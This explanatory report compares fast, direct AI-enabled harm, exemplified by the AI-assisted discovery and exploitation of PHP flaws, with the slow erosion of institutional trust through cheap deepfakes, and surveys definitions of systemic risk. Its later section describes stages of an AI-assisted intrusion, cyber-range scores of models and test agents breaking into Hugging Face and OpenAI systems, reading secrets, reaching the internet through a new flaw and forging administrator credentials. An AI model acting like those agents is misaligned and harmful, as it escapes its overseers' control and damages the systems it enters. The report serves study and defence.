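# Direct and systemic harm from advanced AI: rapid compromise and the gradual erosion of institutions

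## Two ways AI can cause harm, and the terms needed to compare them

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish harm that happens quickly and in one place from harm that builds up slowly through many connected causes. In direct harm, a short causal chain links an identifiable event to identifiable victims, as when a thief uses an AI model to break into a shop's website and copy customers' card numbers. Systemic harm impairs the working of a shared system, such as an institution or a market, and results from many interacting causes. The fast form of direct harm is rapid compromise, in which an attacker or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight) gains unauthorised access to a system. The slow form of systemic harm is gradual erosion, in which an institution or social practice loses its ability to serve its purpose.

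Two cases illustrate the difference between direct and systemic harm. In the first, researchers used AI to find a set of flaws in the programming language PHP within days, and attackers were trying to exploit them within hours of their announcement. In the second, years of cheap AI-generated content may make citizens less willing to believe courts, newspapers and election officials.

### The flaws in PHP

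PHP is free, open-source software used by every site built on the publishing system WordPress. Some estimates cited in DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* put its share at about 70% of websites and web applications, although its adoption seems to be waning. In early August 2026, researchers at Calif, a small American company that tests what kinds of cyberattack new AI models can build, found flaws in PHP that could let an outsider take control of a server. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the initial findings and an unreleased OpenAI model to turn the flaws into a working attack. Researchers had noticed some of these flaws in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Human expertise also went into Calif's work, so the case does not show a model doing everything alone.

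PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October, the day the flaws became public. A cloud provider had already detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and its chief executive soon spoke of millions. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution.

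It is less clear how much damage the attackers did. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, while Amazon's security team described the flaws as "now being broadly exploited in the wild". Those statements are hard to reconcile unless Amazon was counting attempts. There is good evidence about the speed of the events and the cost of the precautions, but much less about stolen data or seized servers.

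PHP is one of many examples. A few years ago, some of the biggest technology providers and open-source projects reported a couple of dozen critical vulnerabilities a month. They now report about 600 in a typical month, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI in Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026).

### Cheap content and public trust

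The second case develops over some years and has no date of disclosure. Convincing text, images and voices become very cheap to produce. Citizens who keep coming across forgeries grow warier, and eventually they also doubt genuine court evidence, accurate reporting and correct election results.

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received a robocall in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID was that of a local political official. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate that AI has made such deception far cheaper, while the cost of tracing and correcting it may not have fallen as fast. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),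 a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. The report also notes researchers' concern that deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio) could make evidence in court less reliable.

The robocall by itself was a direct harm, with an identifiable culprit and recipients. It would contribute to a systemic harm if such calls became so common that voters stopped believing genuine calls from their election office. That loss of trust is mostly a prediction. In *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue that attention should move from the 2024 elections to longer-term dangers, including the further weakening of trustworthy sources of information, but they present these dangers as forecasts. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* summarises a draft article in which the law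 professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI is already weakening the rule of law, universities and the free press, in most instances while working as its makers intended. The loss of trust is therefore a proposed process with a few documented parts, unlike the PHP flaws, which are documented but did an uncertain amount of harm.

### The basic terms

Harm is a setback to people's interests, such as lost money or health, or to the working of something they depend on. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The PHP flaws therefore posed a grave risk on 21 October whether or not anyone lost data that day. A harm pathway is the chain of causes from the development or use of an AI system to a harm. For example, a model finds a flaw, an attacker uses it to enter a hospital's server, and the patients' records end up for sale.

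General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess. A single model may be able to both search PHP for flaws and write a false news story, so both pathways to harm can start from the same product.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a way of using the flaw to gain access, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. Calif found vulnerabilities in PHP and built exploits for them, and PHP's developers wrote the patch. A patch protects only those who install it, and its release also helps attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. The delay between a patch's release and its installation appears to have become more dangerous, based on industry figures in The Costa Rica News. The time attackers needed to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025, while the median time organisations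 took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days.

The remaining terms matter most for the slow pathway. An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles that does a job for a community, such as a court that settles disputes. Institutional trust is the willingness to rely on what an institution produces without checking it oneself, as a voter does when she accepts a count she did not watch. Harm occurs when people lose trust that an institution still deserves, or when the institution loses its ability to deserve trust. Some losses of trust are not harmful, because institutions can be untrustworthy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that institutions were unequal and imperfect before AI. A citizen is right to stop believing a dishonest newspaper, for example.

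A feedback loop is a process whose results act back on its causes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as one. Citizens vote, complain and comment, officials turn this input into decisions, and the published decisions shape what citizens do next. Some loops make a problem grow. For example, when readers lose trust in a newspaper, it sells fewer subscriptions, employs fewer reporters, makes more mistakes and loses more trust.

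Resilience is the size of the largest shock from which a system can recover. A business with offline backups can lose its whole server and reopen within days, while one without them may not survive a much smaller attack. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a society's ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks. A threshold is the point beyond which a system no longer returns to its former state by itself. A newspaper may win its readers back after a bad year, but once it has closed and its reporters have taken other jobs, renewed public interest in news will not reopen it. Bengio and colleagues use "risk threshold" differently, to mean a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk.

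### Where the contrast comes from

By 2019 most analysts divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, such as a fraudster with a cloned voice. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, although the chain of causes is often much longer. They proposed adding structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Technology can change these for the worse even when it works properly and nobody abuses it.

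Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on the war and widen it, even though the railways worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how such a harm could arise even if that question remains unsettled.

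Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest telling the perspectives apart by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If a better-motivated user or a more careful engineer would have greatly lowered the risk, misuse or accident describes the problem well. If the risk would have stayed much the same, the explanation is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. By this test, the New Hampshire robocall was misuse, because one decision not to send it would have spared 25,000 people. A general loss of trust looks structural, because if any one producer of fakes stopped, the others would carry on.

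Harm can also occur without a wrongdoer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public agency that invites comments on a proposed rule and verifies every commenter's identity. Officials have long taken a fluent, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knew and cared about the subject. Once most people have AI write their letters, fluency no longer indicates effort, and officials may misjudge what the public wants even though every letter is genuine and admissible.

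Accidents and misuse can also have structural causes, however. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, and warns that it therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The word people choose still affects whom they hold responsible. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, observed that people readily blame Boeing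 for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) applies similar concerns to software that pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, acts on the world directly and plans over long periods. It describes "systemic, delayed harms", using "systemic" for harms that are pervasively embedded in society and "delayed" for harms that appear some time after their cause. Its example is a rent-setting algorithm that might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. One recommended rent has little effect, but software that advises many landlords can shift rents across a market. The paper also applies "systemic" to racism and misogyny, so its sense of the word is broader than damage to the working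 of a shared system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into three categories. Misuse includes crime with generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of human control over AI systems. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the chapter on them covers labour markets and human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different, legal meaning, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. Bengio and colleagues note that their categories overlap, as the two cases show. An attack through PHP is misuse. Each deliberate fake is also misuse, but the loss of trust that many fakes might cause together would be systemic, because it would come from widespread deployment.

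This overlap occurs because these schemes mainly sort risks by how the harm comes about. The distinction between direct and systemic harm concerns what is damaged and how long the chain of causes is. A malicious person can therefore contribute to systemic harm, and an accident can cause direct harm.

### The claim about detection and repair

Chan and colleagues also made an early version of a claim that now often accompanies the contrast, that systemic harm is harder to detect and repair than direct harm. They described systemic and delayed harms as "harder to analyze than immediate harms", and added that many small actions can have combined effects that are long-lasting and hard to fix.

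Detecting a harm means recognising that it is under way and finding its cause. This differs from finding a vulnerability, because a flaw that nobody uses is a risk that has not yet harmed anyone. The flaws in PHP, for example, went unnoticed for more than ten years. Repairing a harm means restoring what the victims or the system have lost, which may take much more than stopping the cause. The two parts of the claim, detection and repair, need separate tests because a harm can be obvious within the hour and still be permanent, as when a thief publishes patients' medical records.

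## What separates direct from systemic harm

Testing fairly whether systemic harm is harder to detect and repair than direct harm requires definitions that do not build in the answer. If "systemic" meant slow, widespread and hard to trace, systemic harm would be harder to detect by definition. In ordinary use, the contrast between direct and systemic harm combines five properties that often occur together but do not have to.

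### The five properties

Speed is the time between the first harmful act and most of the damage. Spread is the number of people or organisations that suffer the damage. The number of contributing causes is the number of separate acts and conditions that made a real difference to the harm. Ease of attribution is how confidently an investigator can trace the harm to its causes and the people responsible. The last property is what the harm damages, which may be a particular person or asset, such as a patient or a server, or the working of a shared system, such as the courts.

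The table scores the flaws in PHP and the loss of trust through easily made fakes on all five criteria. Much of the loss of trust is still a prediction, so its column describes the process researchers expect.

| Property | The flaws in PHP | Loss of trust through cheap fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast: attackers tried to exploit the flaws within hours of the announcement | Slow: several years, with no clear beginning |
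| Spread | Narrow for each break-in, but very wide in potential | Wide: everyone who relies on courts, newspapers or elections |
| Contributing causes | Few for each break-in: a flaw, an exploit, an attacker and a server without the patch | Many: forgers, websites that spread fakes, honest users of AI, and distrust that is older than AI |
| Ease of attribution | Fairly easy for the flaw, harder for the attacker | Hard: AI is one of several plausible causes |
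| What the harm damages | A server, its data and the people whose data it holds | The public's ability to rely on institutions that deserve trust |

The PHP flaws do not perfectly fit the pattern of direct harm. Their potential spread was enormous, and the British government's precautionary shutdowns inconvenienced people who had not been attacked. Attribution was also easy only in part, because engineers can identify a flaw without learning who sent a particular exploit.

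### Cases in which the properties come apart

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians then had to repair many of the machines by hand. Neither an attacker nor AI caused the outage, but its facts are clear enough to test the distinction between direct and systemic harm. The harm was fast, a single event triggered it, and engineers found the cause the same day. These features suggest direct harm, but the outage also disrupted air travel and healthcare for people who were not CrowdStrike's customers.

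The update triggered the harm but was not its only cause. It did so much damage because thousands of organisations had separately chosen the same product, allowed it to update itself, and had no good way of working without their computers. Passengers of one grounded airline can usually rebook with another, but they have far fewer options when several airlines fail on the same morning. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy, the update set the snow moving, and the organisations' earlier decisions had made the slope steep.

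Financial markets can fail even faster, and with less agreement about the reason. In the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses in little more than half an hour. That autumn, regulators concluded that a large automated sell order had set off the fall and that other traders' programs had made it worse. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash through fake orders. The crash was both fast and systemic, and investigators were still working out its causes long after prices had recovered.

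Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, also leave speed out of their definition of systemic risk. They call a risk systemic if its consequences can affect a large part of society, and they give one fast example and one slow one. A mistake in an electricity grid run by many AI systems could cause a sudden, widespread blackout, while recommendation algorithms on social media can contribute to polarisation over years. The blackout is hypothetical, but the flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage are real cases of harm that was both sudden and systemic.

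Direct harm can also be slow. Intruders entered the guest reservation system of the Starwood hotel chain in 2014, and Marriott, which had since bought Starwood, did not discover them until 2018. Marriott estimated that the breach involved about 339 million guest records. The harm was slow and very widespread, traits people associate with systemic harm, but it was direct because it could be traced from one intrusion to identifiable guests, and the hotels kept taking bookings throughout. The four-year delay also shows that direct harms are not always easy to detect.

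Fraud with cloned voices can cause both kinds of harm. Suppose a caller imitates a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money for an invented emergency. That is a direct harm, and repeating it 10,000 times only adds more direct harms. The frauds also cause systemic harm when they affect people whom no fraudster has called. For example, banks may stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and another father may hang up on his real daughter when she needs help. It then becomes harder for everyone to recognise people by phone. No particular number of frauds marks this point, so identifying it requires evidence about how people and banks behave.

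### A working definition

These cases suggest that direct and systemic harm differ mainly in what they damage and in whether many causes interact to produce them. Either kind can be fast or slow. Spread is a poor guide too, since the Starwood breach involved hundreds of millions of records without becoming systemic. Ease of attribution depends partly on the number of causes, because many causes are harder to untangle. The later argument about detection also requires a definition that leaves out ease of attribution.

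Direct harm requires a short causal chain from an event to identifiable victims. Systemic harm arises when many interacting contributions impair a shared system, and these may include a sudden trigger. Contributions interact when they make one another's effects worse, as when several airlines fail at once and leave passengers no alternative.

One event can cause both direct and systemic harm, so the labels apply to harms rather than events. The CrowdStrike update directly harmed the owners of the crashed computers, who had to pay for repairs, and it also caused systemic harm to air travel. The Starwood breach caused direct harm. Voice fraud directly harms each victim, and it contributes to systemic harm if it makes telephone calls less reliable for everyone else.

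Some cases are hard to classify. If an attacker locks one court's files and the judges postpone a month of hearings, a shared institution has stopped doing its job, but the causal chain is short and the people waiting for hearings are identifiable. "Direct" is the better label as long as the rest of the legal system keeps working. The harm would become systemic if the delays spread to other courts that relied on the same records and had no spare judges, though reasonable people could draw the line in slightly different places.

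Rapid compromise is a fast, direct harm, while gradual erosion is a slow, systemic one. These are probably the most familiar combinations, but systemic harm can also be fast, as in the flash crash, and direct harm can be slow, as with the hidden intruders at Starwood. Comparing rapid compromise with gradual erosion therefore varies both the kind of harm and its speed. If erosion turns out to be harder to detect than a break-in, the reason could be that it is systemic or that it is slow.

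### Other definitions of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites a well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott, which concerns "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Kaufman and Scott drew on studies of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off others across the financial system. A later definition by Schwarcz describes an event that starts a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. These definitions suit a bank run or the CrowdStrike outage better than the loss of public trust, which may have no starting event.

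Hacker and colleagues draw on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to set out four criteria for systemic risk. The potential damage is large. It includes collective harm that can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals, as with the father who no longer trusts the telephone. It may be irreversible. And it arises from complexity, meaning connections that let damage spread in ways nobody can fully predict. The working definition above also includes collective harm and interaction, but it leaves out irreversibility. The flash crash mostly reversed itself within the hour, and including irreversibility would settle in advance whether systemic harm is harder to repair.

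They also distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

- A single model can become so common that its errors appear everywhere at once. A biased language model, for example, could distort hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- Several models can fail in the same way because their developers trained them on similar data. Trading programs might then all sell at the same moment.
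- A company can build a model into a large online platform. Hacker and colleagues' example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent on a large scale.
- An institution can build a model into its decisions, as when police use predictions based on biased records to decide where to patrol.

These levels describe where a problem starts, so they supplement a definition rather than replace it. They also help explain why the table's entry for spread is doubtful. PHP is ordinary software rather than an AI model, but so many websites depend on it that it creates the same weakness as a single dominant model.

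*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) takes a broader approach, using "systemic" for large-scale risks to society. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that finance uses the word differently. They screened 1,781 documents, selected 86, and sorted the risks described there into 13 categories with 50 contributing sources of risk. The categories include democracy, the economy, information, discrimination and the environment, but also security, warfare and loss of control over AI.

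They conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and "tend to be cumulative rather than sudden events". That describes the loss of trust well but fits less well with some of their own categories, such as cyber warfare and accidents with nuclear weapons, which could do most of their damage in a day. This is probably because they sort risks by the part of life at stake and by scale, neither of which determines speed. Their review also records what academics have written about these risks without judging how plausible each one is, so it is better evidence of how researchers use the word "systemic" than of how such harms usually develop.

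### The legal meaning in the European Union

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model's developer to the businesses that build products on it.

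This definition does not refer to speed or the number of causes. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, therefore mentions both disinformation that threatens democratic values and a single event whose chain reaction could affect an entire city.

A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives AI companies a voluntary way to comply with this part of the Act. A copy of its safety rules, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four specified systemic risks:

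- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The entry for cyber offence includes automated discovery of vulnerabilities and generation of exploits, which Calif's researchers used AI to do with PHP. An advanced model with that ability can therefore pose a systemic risk under the law, even if every break-in that follows is a direct harm to one website. The two uses of "systemic" are compatible because the law applies it to a risk from a model, while the working definition applies it to a harm that has already occurred.

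The Code also lists characteristics that help make a risk systemic. Some, such as chain reactions and damage that is hard to reverse, are familiar from finance. Others point towards sudden attacks. One is "high velocity", meaning that the risk could materialise faster than anyone can respond. Another is "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events cause disproportionate damage. This is almost the opposite of a harm that builds up from many small contributions.

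The Code covers gradual erosion less clearly. Harmful manipulation includes "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, so a campaign of fake calls from politicians might qualify. The citizens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' example would not, because they use AI to write genuine letters and nobody is trying to distort anything. Companies that sign the Code must also look for risks beyond the four it lists, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes, public mental health and economic security. This requirement could cover erosion without a manipulator, but a company would have to identify that risk itself.

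Hacker and colleagues consider the Act's definition too narrow. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A smaller model embedded in critical infrastructure could escape the rules, while a larger one that few people use would fall under them. They also argue that finance researchers study systemic risk as a product of interactions between components, whereas the Act ties it to the abilities of a single model. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and lists risks to civic discourse and elections. Other scholars criticise that law for never defining systemic risk.

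The narrower scope has some justification. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the computing threshold could soon capture hundreds of models that are no longer the most advanced. Rules aimed at the most advanced models make sense for cyber offence, where the newest models may find flaws that older ones miss. They make less sense for cheap fakes, because a forger does not need the best model to imitate a voice or write a false news story.

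### Whether systemic harm belongs under "safety"

A related dispute is over how broadly to define "safety". In traditional safety engineering, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that people who work on AI now use the word much more broadly. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that ideas about harm tend to expand over time. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated and deliberate aggression between children, but now also covers adults at work and messages online.

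On their account, AI safety has expanded to include milder harms, such as effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, such as human extinction and systemic injustice. They count damage to trust in democratic institutions as a systemic injustice. The charge of stretching the concept therefore applies as much to people who worry about catastrophes as to those who worry about democratic institutions.

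Fearnley and Habli quote two critics of expanding AI safety. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency that protects workers from physical injury also having to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off staff in work. Both fear that the field will take on more than it can do and that "safety" will become too vague to guide anyone.

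Fearnley and Habli also see benefits in the expansion, though they do not decide whether it is good on balance. A broader view can reveal how different harms combine, and it obliges developers to state exactly which harms they have considered when they argue that a system is safe.

Supporters of a broader meaning of "safety" argue that the old one suited older machines. A factory robot could injure a worker, but it could hardly change how a country debates politics. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) collects several statements of this view. Britain's AI Safety Institute counted influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, included the erosion of democratic institutions through misinformation. In the journal *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that making advanced AI safe also means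 reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. The broadest position treats any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, so it includes work on systemic harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes this position as ubiquitous among researchers in the field.

Fearnley and colleagues accept only part of this case. They would extend safety to psychological harm, such as the distress an abusive chatbot can cause, but leave systemic harm to the wider field of AI ethics. Their main reason is practical. Safety engineers identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and judge whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so engineers cannot find them by testing a model's output.

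In a bow-tie analysis, one of the methods Fearnley and colleagues describe, engineers put an unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then add measures that could prevent the event or limit the damage. Fearnley and colleagues apply the method to a chatbot that produces abusive text. It would work equally well for a break-in through PHP, but it is hard to apply to a gradual loss of trust, which has no obvious event to put in the middle.

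This is a good argument against handing systemic harm to safety engineers with their present tools, but it gives no reason to think the harm is less serious or less real. The label still matters because, as Fearnley and Habli point out, a field's boundaries influence which risks receive funding and what kind of regulation governments pursue. Anyone who moves systemic harm out of "safety" should therefore be able to say who will study it instead and who will pay them.

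## How a rapid compromise unfolds

A rapid compromise usually has nine stages. An attacker discovers a flaw, builds an exploit, gains access to a machine, spreads to others, and then does harm, such as copying or locking data. The defender detects the intrusion, contains it, installs a patch, and checks that the flaw is fixed. The order varies, and some attacks skip stages. An attacker with a stolen password, for example, doesn't need to find a flaw or build an exploit.

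AI can change the cost, speed and number of attempts at every stage, for both attackers and defenders. For example, suppose that 100,000 medical clinics use the same appointment-booking program, each on its own server, and that the program has a flaw nobody has noticed. In a well-documented real case from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets.

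### Discovery and exploit

Skilled people used to take weeks or months to look for flaws in a large program. A model can read the code much faster, and an attacker can run many copies of it on many programs at once. A program's developer can do the same, and can also fix the flaws it finds. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute tried this on a test copy of their own research platform. In two weeks, they used several models to find configuration mistakes and fixed several real ones. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of similar work, reports that teams got the best results when they gave models narrow tasks within a structured process and had a human expert check anything important.

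Making flaws easier to find helps both attackers and developers, though not equally. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the developer has to find all the serious ones and sort them from false alarms.

Turning a flaw into a working exploit was once a separate obstacle. OpenAI's models helped Calif overcome it with PHP. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular of the OpenAI model released in September 2026, found an average success rate of 100% on self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 85%. Working exploits also help defenders decide which of many reported flaws to fix first.

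### Access, spread and effect

An attacker can enter a clinic's server with the exploit or an exposed password. AI agents let the attacker try thousands of clinics at once and adjust the method wherever an attempt fails. Most defences at this stage are old, such as disconnecting systems that do not need to be online and requiring more than a password to log in. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends both, and acknowledges in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that none of his advice is new.

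The attacker then tries to move from the booking server to more valuable machines, such as the one that holds patients' records. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also shared passwords and techniques, so each agent could use what the others had found. A clinic can slow the attacker down by keeping its systems separate and giving each program only the permissions it needs. It can also use AI to look for overly broad permissions.

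The effect may last much longer than the attack. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after what Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* calls an AI-powered hack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model ran the whole attack or that it wrote one deceptive email, so these cases are weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

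### Detection and containment

Computers record far more unusual events than people can investigate. Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to SecurityBrief UK, this let investigators reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

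Newer models may have helped attackers less with evasion than with breaking in. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was better at breaking in. One company tested only two models, but the results give defenders some reason to invest in monitoring.

Containment means cutting the attacker off, for instance by disconnecting machines and cancelling passwords. Agents can do a lot while people decide how to respond. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. Defenders can shorten the delay by letting software disconnect suspicious machines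 automatically, but a false alarm could then shut down a working service, such as a clinic's booking system.

### The patch and the final test

Suppose the booking program's developer releases a patch, and every 30 days half of the remaining unpatched clinics install it. The share of clinics still open to attack after *t* days is then (1/2)^(*t*/30). An attacker who is ready on day 5 can reach about 89,000 of the 100,000 clinics, compared with 50,000 on day 30.

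A clinic that installs the patch on the first day protects itself from this exploit but removes only one target. Bringing the first attack forward by 25 days affects the total harm far more than any single clinic's defences do.

The Costa Rica News reports that the time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025, while the median time to finish patching rose from 32 days to 43. If half of the remaining organisations patch in each median period, about 26% were still unpatched when attacks began in 2018 and about 89% in 2025. Slower patching alone would have raised the share only to 36%, whereas faster attacks alone would have raised it to 86%. These estimates are rough, because some organisations patch at once and others never do, but faster attacks account for most of the change.

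For only 10% of clinics to remain unpatched on day 5, the number of unpatched clinics would have to halve every 36 hours. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, but they may not patch that quickly. AI can help write and test a patch, but each clinic still has to install it and check that its other software works. Even very fast patching would not have stopped the earliest attempts to exploit the PHP flaw, which came four days before the fix. Organisations also need barriers that still work when one program has an unknown flaw.

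The last stage is to test that the hole is closed, but checking only the known route can miss others. In early July, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory, a service that supplied software to the isolated computers used for tests. The staff rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents' first attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but on 8 July they succeeded through a different, previously unknown flaw. A better test would have set agents to look for new routes before the service went back into use.

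An attacker can also keep using stolen credentials after a patch. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage. They used it to create new administrator credentials for themselves.

### How capable the models are

AISI has used two kinds of test to measure how well models carry out these attacks. In the simpler kind, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

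In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the February 2026 estimate at 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

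The doubling times are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure that model's limit. AISI also restricts how much text a model may process on each task, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do. However, leaving out any single earlier model only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

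The harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, though it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial equipment.

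AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The designers predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
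|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

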